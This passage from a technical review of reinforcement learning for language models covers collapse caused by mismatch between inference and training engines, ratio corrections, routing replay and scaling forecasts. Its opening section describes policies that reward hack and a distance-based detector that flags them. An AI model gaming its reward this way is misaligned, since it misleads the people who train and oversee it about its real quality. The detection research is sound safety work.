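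For four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the vectors of SFT answers formed a cluster. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far outside it, while normal answers from the tuned policy stayed close. Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the idea of "how many standard deviations from the mean" to many dimensions. For a cluster with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

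$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

If the cluster is normally distributed, each distance corresponds to a probability. They flag an answer as an outlier when an SFT answer would be at least that far away less than 1% of the time. With a two-dimensional vector, the cut-off would be a distance of 3.0. About 1% of ordinary SFT answers should be flagged by chance, so a much higher share during training is a sign of reward hacking and a possible reason to stop.

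The team also subtracted this distance from the reward, in place of a KL penalty. A KL penalty penalizes any change in token probabilities, including harmless changes of wording, whereas the distance changes only when the vector does. With GPT-4 as judge, the Llama-2-7B policy trained this way won 57% of helpfulness comparisons against the same set-up with a KL penalty, and lost 13%. On harmlessness, it won only 30% and lost 24%. On Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM without the distance penalty won 30% of harmlessness comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and lost 38%.

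GPT-4 both labelled the hacked answers and judged the final comparisons, so a bias in GPT-4 could affect both results. A policy penalized for leaving the cluster might also learn to exploit errors within it, where the outlier test would miss them. The test might also flag a policy that moved away from the cluster because it became much better than its SFT version, so engineers should have people read the flagged answers before stopping a run.

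## Why does reinforcement learning collapse on current large models?

Wang's team traced several collapses to misleading scores from a reward model. But training can also collapse when a program checks every answer and the reward is almost never wrong. Recent work links many of these failures to a gap between the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them. The six main studies below all trained models on mathematics or number puzzles with a rule-based checker, so errors in a learned reward can't explain their collapses. This also means their results may not fully apply to RLHF.

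### How fresh samples become off-policy

The policy gradient assumes that the model being trained generated the samples it learns from. Large pipelines split generation and training between two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the samples because it is fast, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. With the same weights, both engines should give every token the same probability, but in practice their probabilities differ.

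One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Real programs usually keep more digits while they add, so their errors are smaller. The two engines divide large sums among a GPU's processors differently, so they add the same numbers in different orders. The order can also change within one engine when it handles more or fewer answers at once.

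*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces an exact inference engine called VeXact and gives an example from Qwen3-8B of the inference and training engines disagreeing despite having the same weights. In an answer to a competition problem, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine rated a colon and a line break most likely, at 56%. The engines agreed closely on most other words in the sentence. In a training run on Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could be close to 1, which means that one engine gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

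Mixture-of-experts models make this worse. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. If two experts score 2.001 and 2.000, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. The token then passes through different weights, and later layers may choose different experts too. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw outputs of the two engines. In a dense model, the differences were all small, as expected from rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were small but a few were very large, and large differences were more common when the engines chose different experts in more layers.

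Staleness is a separate cause, and it grows with the number of updates on each batch. If a batch has 8,192 answers and each update uses 1,024, the last update uses answers that the model generated seven updates earlier. In an asynchronous pipeline, the inference engine keeps generating answers during training, so several versions of the model may contribute to a single answer.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two causes. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the answer in the inference engine, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the same weights in the training engine, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy after some updates. For each token,

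$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

If the training engine gives a token 10% more probability than the inference engine did, and later updates raise it by another 5%, the full ratio of the current training probability to the inference probability is 1.155. PPO's usual ratio includes only the factor of 1.05 from the later updates (staleness), so PPO's clip doesn't limit the mismatch between the engines.

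Simpler faults can have a similar effect. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that if a pipeline passes text between the engines instead of token IDs, the text may be split into different tokens the second time. Postponing long answers to a later batch also makes each batch unrepresentative of what the policy writes. Engineers can remove both faults, but rounding and staleness are harder to avoid.

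### When a token-by-token loss is good enough

A checker scores the whole answer. If another policy generated the answer, an exact correction has to weight it by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio is the product of all the answer's token ratios, and it varies so widely that the gradient becomes too noisy to use. Most methods instead weight each token by its own ratio, and the Qwen team worked out when this is justified.

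Write each token's ratio as $1+\delta_t$. Multiplying out the product gives

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \text{terms such as } \delta_1\delta_2$$

If every $\delta_t$ is small enough, the product terms are negligible. What remains, multiplied by the reward $R$, has the gradient

$$R \sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

which is REINFORCE with a ratio on each token. The token-level loss is therefore a first-order approximation to the expected reward for whole answers. It is accurate only while mismatch and staleness both stay small.

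How small they must be depends on the length of the answer. Suppose every token has a ratio of 1.001:

| Tokens in the answer | Exact product | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 11 |

The table assumes that every error has the same sign, which is the worst case. If each ratio were equally likely to be 0.1% above or below 1, the errors would mostly cancel, and the product after 1,000 tokens would typically be within about 3% of 1. A small consistent error can therefore move the product further from 1 than a larger random error would.

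*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in an uncorrected gradient is at most $C\,T^2$, where $T$ is the answer's length and $C$ depends on the mismatch per token. The length is squared because a longer answer contains more errors and each error also changes the text on which later tokens depend. Going from a 75-token summary to a 7,500-token solution raises this limit 10,000-fold. The actual error may be far below the limit, but the limit's growth is a good reason not to expect tests on short summaries to reveal the problem.

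The Qwen team tested the theory on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They trained on 4,096 mathematics problems with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. To enlarge the mismatch between the inference and training engines, they ran inference in an 8-bit format and training in BF16. Their algorithm was REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline, a PPO-style clip, and the full ratio as a weight on each token.

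With only one update per batch, so that no data was stale, this simple algorithm was stable and performed best. Removing the ratio that corrects for the mismatch made entropy drop sharply, and training soon collapsed. Averaging the loss within each answer first, as the original GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the final accuracy. The results support the theory, though the 8-bit format probably made the correction matter more than it would in a pipeline that uses BF16 throughout.

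### The same disagreement can give different ratios

Let $p$ be the training engine's probability for a token, $q$ the inference engine's, and $k = p/q$ the mismatch ratio. Yu and colleagues show that $k$ depends on how confident the model is as well as on how much the engines disagree. They measure the disagreement as a difference in log-odds:

$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{\varepsilon} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

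Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ gives $(1-p)e^{\varepsilon} = p(1-q)/q = p/q - p$. Adding $p$ to each side then gives

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose $e^\varepsilon = 4$. If $p = 0.2$, the ratio is $0.2 + 0.8\times 4 = 3.4$, and the inference engine's probability was 5.9%. If $p = 0.99$, the ratio is only 1.03, and the inference engine's probability was 96.1%. The log-odds differ by the same amount in both cases, but the ratio stays close to 1 for the confident token.

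The spread of $\varepsilon$ depends little on confidence. When Yu's team measured it on a mixture-of-experts model, it changed by less than a factor of two across tokens whose uncertainty, $1-p$, ranged over six orders of magnitude. A fixed limit on $k$ therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens and misses equally unusual disagreements on confident ones.

Some limit on $k$ is still necessary. Weighting by the exact ratio removes the bias in each token's probability but adds noise, because $k$ can become arbitrarily large when the inference engine's probability is very low. In one trained model, tokens with $k$ above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in $k$, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

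### What each limit on the ratio gives up

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces $k$ with $\min(k, C)$. With $C = 2$, the uncertain token above gets a weight of 2 instead of 3.4, and the confident token keeps its weight of 1.03. This controls the noise, but it also underweights the tokens whose probabilities the inference engine most underestimated, which are mainly tokens the model was unsure about.

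Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which limits $e^\varepsilon$ instead. In terms of the ratio, the weight becomes

$$\min\big(k,\; 1+\lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the limit is 2.84 for the uncertain token and 1.023 for the confident one. CIS still introduces bias but spreads it more evenly. It also needs a minimum value for $1-p$. Otherwise the limit for very confident tokens is so close to 1 that it cuts off ordinary rounding errors, which removed all the benefit in the paper's test.

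IcePop gives a token zero weight if its ratio falls outside a chosen interval. With an interval of 0.5 to 2, it would drop the uncertain token, so the token couldn't distort the update, but the model would also learn nothing from it.

CISPO limits a different ratio, the one between the current and old policies in the training engine. When PPO's clip would remove a token's gradient, CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps its gradient, so the model still learns from that token, but the policy can also keep moving in the same direction. The Qwen team warn that this can make training unstable, because their own runs without clipping collapsed early. Those runs allowed weights of up to 5, whereas CISPO keeps them close to 1, so they weren't a direct test of CISPO. The original CISPO also doesn't correct the engine mismatch.

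GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1, GSPO's ratio is 1.002, so a single change of expert has little effect. But GSPO can't correct that token separately, and when an answer's ratio passes the limit, the clip removes all its tokens, including those on which the policies agree.

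Yu's team compared these methods on three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests, over three random seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
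| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS came first each time, but its lead over IcePop was only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and results for a single method often varied by about half a point between seeds. GSPO's rank varied from last to second depending on the model. Training without any correction improved all three models on average, so this test compares the quality of runs that mostly did not collapse. It provides little evidence about which method prevents collapse in a long run on harder problems.

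Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that it matters which tokens a limit affects. On Qwen1.5-MoE, they lowered the TIS limit to 1.13 so that it truncated about as many tokens as CIS (4.3% against 3.8%). Average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below the untrained model's. Raising the smallest weights also ruined training, with an average accuracy of 6.0%.

Zhang and colleagues ran a harsher test of whether training collapses, using Qwen3-4B-Base and answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Of the corrections they tried, only TIS prevented collapse. With most of the others, including one that dropped tokens with ratios above 2, training collapsed later than in the uncorrected run but more severely. IcePop, which also drops tokens, had beaten TIS on two of Yu's three models. A method that gives better accuracy in a short run can evidently still be less safe in a long one.

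The VeXact team combined TIS with a rule that rejects an entire answer if its accumulated mismatch is too large. On Qwen3-1.7B, the combination nearly matched the reward of a run with no mismatch. Rejecting answers wastes the computation used to generate them, and long answers may be more likely to exceed a fixed limit because they accumulate more mismatch. Choosing the limits is also largely trial and error without a mismatch-free run for comparison.

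### Fixing the experts during training

Mixture-of-experts models allow a more direct remedy called routing replay, which makes the training engine use the same experts each time it processes a token. It has two common versions. R2 replays the experts that the training engine chose before the updates began, which reduces the effect of staleness. R3 replays the inference engine's choices, which also reduces the mismatch between the two engines.

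Both R2 and R3 optimise a slightly different model from the one that will generate the next batch. After a few updates, the router may select an expert that isn't on the recorded list for a token. That expert receives no gradient from the token, even though the new policy would use it. R2 doesn't change the first update on each batch, while R3 can change every update.

The Qwen team tested both versions of routing replay, R2 and R3, with two, four and eight updates per batch. Training was stable only with both clipping and routing replay. R2 performed better than R3 with two updates, but R3 did better with four and eight. R2 could not keep training stable when the number of updates was high. With one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch without improving accuracy, so the change it makes to the model can hurt accuracy as much as reducing the mismatch helps.

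Once training was stable, runs with different numbers of updates per batch reached similar peak accuracy. In another test, the team started a different mixture-of-experts model from three sets of example answers, each from a different teacher model, and the final scores were again similar. At least on these problems, routing replay mainly helped by letting the team reuse samples without a collapse. It did not produce a better model than careful training on fresh samples.

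In *PR²*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to keep the recorded experts from going out of date by adding a small predictor to each router. The predictor learns how the router's choices change over a few updates. If the router now selects experts 3 and 7 for a token but is shifting towards 3 and 9, the predictor can select 3 and 9 in advance, so expert 9 already receives gradients from the token. The training engine then keeps these experts fixed for the whole batch, as in ordinary routing replay.

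They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and measured average accuracy in percent on four mathematics competitions:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with R2 | GRPO with PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 |

PR² gains 8 to 13 points over R2 on the Qwen model, but only 1.2 to 3.4 on Moonlight-16B-A3B and 0.2 to 0.8 on OLMoE-1B-7B. The predictor also improved the choice of experts less than the large gains on Qwen might suggest. With two updates per batch, the recorded experts in a layer exactly matched the current router's choice 88.8% of the time for R2 and 91.5% for PR². The tables do not include variation between training runs, so the Qwen result needs replication.

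PR² also has drawbacks. It uses the predicted experts when it records the old policy's probabilities, so a bad prediction affects the training data. Its predictor learns from changes between updates on the same batch, so it has nothing to learn from if each batch gets only one update.

### Making the engines agree

Another approach is to reduce the disagreement before it reaches the loss. FP16, an older 16-bit format, keeps three more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. But it covers a much narrower range. Numbers above 65,504 overflow, which can be a problem even in models with under 200 million parameters.

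Greater precision was not enough in two of the studies. In Yu's comparison, FP16 improved average accuracy over no correction by at most 0.3 points. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16. Mixture-of-experts models have an additional difficulty, because even a tiny error can change which expert scores highest. Some teams use 32-bit numbers for the output layer and 16-bit numbers for most of the network, which can also affect final performance.

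Vocabulary pruning removes the least likely tokens from the model's choices, much as NLPO did. The identity above allows the largest ratios for these tokens. Both engines must then rescale the remaining probabilities in the same way. If the remaining tokens held 99% of the probability and only the inference engine rescaled them, each ratio would be 0.99 and the product over 1,000 tokens would be 0.00004. Li and colleagues therefore advise having the inference engine report the probabilities it actually sampled from. Even with matching probabilities, the policy can't try an excluded token that would begin a better answer.

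VeXact eliminates the mismatch by running the same model code as the training engine and fixing the order of every addition, so the two engines' probabilities match to the last bit. Fixed ordering is slower than the methods ordinary inference engines use, but an exact engine can help settle whether the mismatch causes collapse or only accompanies it.

### Is the cause rounding, optimisation or stale weights?

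The VeXact team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using REINFORCE with one update per batch, and changed only the inference engine. With vLLM, the model improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. Training the dense Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact, so changes in expert selection can't be the only cause of instability.

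They also ran GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93, so this amount of staleness was harmless when the training and inference engines' probabilities matched. With vLLM, the result depended on which engine supplied the old probability in PPO's ratio. When the training engine recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the inference engine supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely. VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds and in a test on Llama 3.2.

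Using the inference engine's probability wasn't enough because the gradient still improved the training engine's version of the policy, and some of those changes had the wrong effect when the inference engine used the new weights. In a short test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

These experiments are strong evidence that numerical mismatch can cause a collapse. Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch depends on training as well as on the engines. Their Qwen3-4B-Base runs took one update per batch, yet the mismatch grew sharply around step 300, when accuracy collapsed. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small with the same engines and number format. They suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into a region where the network amplifies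 rounding errors.

Longer answers may explain part of the increase in mismatch, because the measure adds up the differences in log-probability over a whole answer. It therefore rises with length even if the mismatch per token is constant. Average answer length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, but the mismatch didn't jump until roughly 200 steps later, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

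They turned this delay into a rule for lowering the learning rate. The program records the step at which answer length surges, multiplies it by 1.8 to get an interval, and halves the learning rate once per interval until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came at about step 110. Halving every 204 steps worked best and every 125 steps also worked, but halving every 250 steps only postponed the collapse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the surge came at about step 90 and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, so it is only a starting point for tuning.

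A lower learning rate should help against gradient noise, because halving the rate halves the expected progress per step but cuts the penalty from noise to a quarter. It helps less against a consistent bias, because the bias's main effect also halves and so stays the same size relative to the progress. In that case, a lower rate might only delay the damage. A lower rate also slows learning, so the schedule waits for a warning sign before reducing the rate.

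In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues measured mismatch and staleness separately. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, with a reward of 1 or −1. When the inference engine used an 8-bit format, the numerical difference stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout. When the engine kept its original weights for all 40 steps, the difference due to staleness grew about a hundredfold.

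They explain the growth as a feedback loop. Each update moves the model further from the stale copy that writes the answers. The larger gap biases the next update, which can push the model further away again. Numerical mismatch also biases each update, but in their runs that bias stayed about the same size.

One of the corrections they tested, score centering, relies on the same fact that a baseline does, which is that $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This average generally isn't zero over another policy's samples, so score centering estimates it at each position and subtracts it. The table gives test accuracy in percent after 40 steps for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2%.

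| Correction | 8-bit inference engine | Stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clip | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| TIS | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| TIS and score centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Training with fresh weights and BF16 reached 46.5%. Score centering therefore made up for the whole loss from the 8-bit format, but no correction came close to offsetting the effect of stale weights. PPO's clip failed in this test because its ratio compared the policy with the training engine's version at the start of each batch, so the ratio left out the gap that had built up in earlier batches. Li and colleagues think this is why their result differs from earlier work in which PPO worked despite stale samples.

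For this reason, their own method corrects the ratios and sometimes also copies the current weights into the inference engine. The timing depends on the effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$, where $\rho$ is the staleness ratio. The effective sample size is 1 if all the ratios are 1. If half are 0 and half are 2, it is 0.5, so the batch carries about as much information as one half its size. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model with TIS, it fell below 0.5 at step 11, the same step at which the policy began to diverge from a normal run. Copying the weights at that point prevented the collapses that remained when the team used clipping alone.

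Stale weights can't explain the collapse in Zhang's runs, which used each batch for only one update. The growing mismatch in those runs must have come from numerical disagreement between engines with the same weights, which Li and colleagues found to be roughly constant. But Li and colleagues measured this over 40 steps in models that had not collapsed, and the mismatch in Zhang's runs also stayed low for most of the first 300 steps. The numerical mismatch may be steady while training is stable and grow only as the weights change further.

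The VeXact and learning-rate results are also compatible, because a collapse may require both a numerical error and updates large enough to amplify it. Removing either would then help. None of these studies tested an exact engine across a range of learning rates, so it isn't clear how large the updates could become with one before training failed for another reason. For current large models, the evidence favours treating the mismatch as a cause of collapse while also limiting how often training reuses each batch.

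### What a learned reward might change

The mismatch arises before a person or model scores the answer, so it must also be present in RLHF and RLAIF when one engine generates the answers and another trains the model. Its effect may be smaller there, because chat answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning answers in these studies. An RLHF run on a reasoning model would lose most of this advantage because its answers would be longer.

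The KL penalty could also make a difference. Neither Zhang's runs nor the Qwen team's used one. In RLHF, it might keep the weights away from regions where the mismatch grows. But the pipeline estimates the penalty from the same mismatched samples, so the estimate has errors too.

The existing RLHF results are only suggestive. Staleness might explain why GRPO was less stable than PPO in Hou's runs, but the team didn't measure staleness. Chang's mixture-of-experts model improved with a learned reward, which shows that such training can work for a while. But the released checkpoint came from iteration 29, and many of the collapses above appeared only after hundreds of steps.

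A learned reward also makes a collapse harder to diagnose, because a noisy reward model can produce similar symptoms. To tell the two causes apart, engineers can record both engines' probabilities for the same tokens and check whether they diverge before quality falls. The KL divergence between the new and old policies is not a reliable substitute. In the VeXact team's GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, it stayed close to the healthy run's level for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

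## Can small runs predict the results of large ones?

Several of the collapses on large models came only after hundreds of training steps, so a short test would have missed them. But few teams can afford to train every candidate method at full length. In pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, researchers fit curves to the results of small runs to predict those of large ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried the same for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time.

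Most of their runs trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and a program checked the answers. Answers could be up to about 14,000 tokens long. Every 100 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems, and the pass rate was the share of these answers that were correct. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts and 17 billion parameters active for each token.

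### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint, $C_{\text{mid}}$, is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. The exponent $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. A run makes 90% of its gain by three times the midpoint if $B = 2$, and by nine times if $B = 1$.

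Two hypothetical recipes both start at 0.30. The first has a ceiling of 0.52, an exponent of 2 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61, an exponent of 1.5 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The first recipe scores higher than the second until about 2,900 GPU-hours, and lower after that. An engineer choosing a recipe for a longer run would pick the wrong one by comparing the scores at 1,000 hours, but can avoid this mistake if the early part of each curve is enough to estimate $A$.

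Khatri's team saw a similar pattern when it raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but the midpoint moved from 2,542 GPU-hours to 11,272. According to the fitted curves, the run with shorter answers had made 79% of its gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers had made only 18%. Runs with larger batches also learned more slowly and reached a higher ceiling.

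### How hard was the forecast?

In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest 1,500, then continued training to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the forecast. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours on Scout also predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeat runs of the final recipe gave values of $A$ that varied by at most 0.015, so the team treats 0.02 as the margin of error.

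Predicting the effect of doubling the compute is easy when a run is already close to its ceiling. According to the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The total gain can't exceed 0.645, so the forecast rise was at most about 0.03. A forecast of no further improvement would have been almost as accurate. The Scout forecast was somewhat harder because it covered the rise from 90% to 98% of the total gain as compute nearly tripled.

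The predicted ceiling still depended on the choice of curve. When the team fitted a power law, the usual choice in pretraining, to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the actual pass rate leveled off near 0.65.

Many of the comparisons between methods use much shorter runs, of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The team evaluated the model about every 150 GPU-hours, which leaves roughly 15 points for estimating three parameters. The 0.02 margin comes from longer runs of a stable recipe, so it probably understates the error in these comparisons.

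The held-out problems came from the same dataset as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while the held-out pass rate was still rising, so an accurate forecast of that pass rate does not guarantee similar gains on other tests.

### Other curves fit as well

A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B-Base, also with checkable rewards (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). They compared the sigmoid with a log-linear curve, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of GRPO, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

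Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart. The second invented recipe shows why. When its sigmoid is plotted against the logarithm of compute, the tangent at the midpoint stays within 0.01 of the curve from 1,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours, but at 16,000 GPU-hours the tangent predicts 0.70 and the sigmoid 0.60.

When Cheng, Huang and colleagues extended their two runs, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run that also included programming problems levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. An estimate of $A$ from a run that hasn't started to flatten therefore depends heavily on assuming that the run will flatten. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and less so for programming and planning.

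*Predictable GRPO* (2026) proposes another curve, with three phases, that explains at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models. Several different curves can evidently fit the same kind of run, so a close fit is weak evidence for any of them. Forecasting far beyond the fitted data is a better test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests forecasts at 10 or 100 times the compute used for fitting, though not on language models. The fitted laws were accurate, but in the game Craftax the best result for each amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training.

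All the language-model forecasts so far concern a longer run of the same model. Scout's ceiling of 0.71 needed its own fit and could not have come from Khatri's curve for the 8-billion-parameter model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible link between models, finding that a model's loss on held-out text after pretraining strongly predicted its performance after reinforcement learning, more closely than it predicted the score after SFT. This may help an engineer choose which model to train, but it doesn't show which algorithm will remain stable on it.

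### The curve cannot predict a collapse

The sigmoid only rises, so it can't represent a run that improves and then breaks down. Khatri's baseline, a version of GRPO with a higher upper limit on the clip, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Training stayed stable until about 5,000 GPU-hours with that limit raised to 0.26, about 6,000 with a higher-precision output layer, and about 7,000 with the CISPO loss. All four runs would have looked stable in a test of 3,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the baseline at that point would have predicted a ceiling that the run never reached.

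The share of answers cut off at the length limit gave some warning of instability. Training usually became unstable when this share was 10% to 15%. With the final recipe, ScaleRL, it stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model, and below 2% throughout on Scout. Engineers can monitor this share in a short run, but a low value early on doesn't guarantee that it will stay low.

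Some failures also changed with model size. Several runs with GSPO, which uses one probability ratio for the whole answer, suddenly lost performance. The team could recover the 8-billion-parameter model by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but on Scout the instability returned after repeated restarts. The team looked for a programming error and found none. If they had tested only the smaller model, GSPO would have seemed inconvenient but usable.

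Comparing ceilings can also hide a collapse. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits sigmoids to most of its runs, but for unstable runs that don't fit, it uses the best score before the collapse as the ceiling. This is sensible for choosing a checkpoint, but an engineer choosing a method also needs to know how many runs collapsed and when.

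### Why a useful part can look redundant

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of the baseline at a time. Computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers in both the sampling and training programs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the largest effects in the study. This layer produces the scores that become token probabilities, and earlier work had found that the mismatch between the two programs was especially large there.

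They then combined the best choices in ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Going back to the ordinary output layer now made little difference for the dense model. None of the reversals moved the ceiling by more than the 0.02 margin of error, and the versions differed mostly in how quickly they reached it.

The most likely explanation is that two parts of ScaleRL protect against the same problem. The 32-bit layer makes the probabilities from the two programs agree more closely. CISPO caps the weight of any token whose ratio is too large, which limits the damage when they disagree. Suppose the ceiling is 0.61 with either protection or both, and 0.52 with neither. Adding one to the baseline then raises the ceiling by 0.09, but removing one from the full recipe leaves it unchanged. An engineer who concluded from the removal tests that both were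 useless, and removed them, would lower the ceiling to 0.52.

The team did not report removing both together, so this explanation is untested. It does fit the result on Scout, where ScaleRL did better with the 32-bit layer than without it. The mismatch tends to be larger in mixture-of-experts models, perhaps too large for CISPO's cap to handle alone.

Tuning also complicates the comparison of losses. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the fitted ceiling rose and then fell as the team raised the clip's upper limit. CISPO gave much the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. DAPO's lower ceiling in the first round may therefore partly reflect its settings. Inside ScaleRL, it reached about the same ceiling as CISPO, with an exponent of 1.77 compared with CISPO's 2.01.

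The study also compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, with dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation and not dividing at all. The results were similar. For mathematics with a checker, at least, this choice seems to matter much less than the loss or the numerical precision.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The best settings can also change with the length of the run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, study how to divide a fixed number of sampled answers,

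$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each batch, $n$ the number of answers to each problem, and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of 1,024,000 answers allows 4,000 updates if the model writes 8 answers to each problem, but only 500 if it writes 64.

The study trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and rewards of 1 or 0. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two sets of problems, one easy and one hard. The model initially solved the easy problems on 30% to 60% of attempts and the hard ones on at most about 6%.

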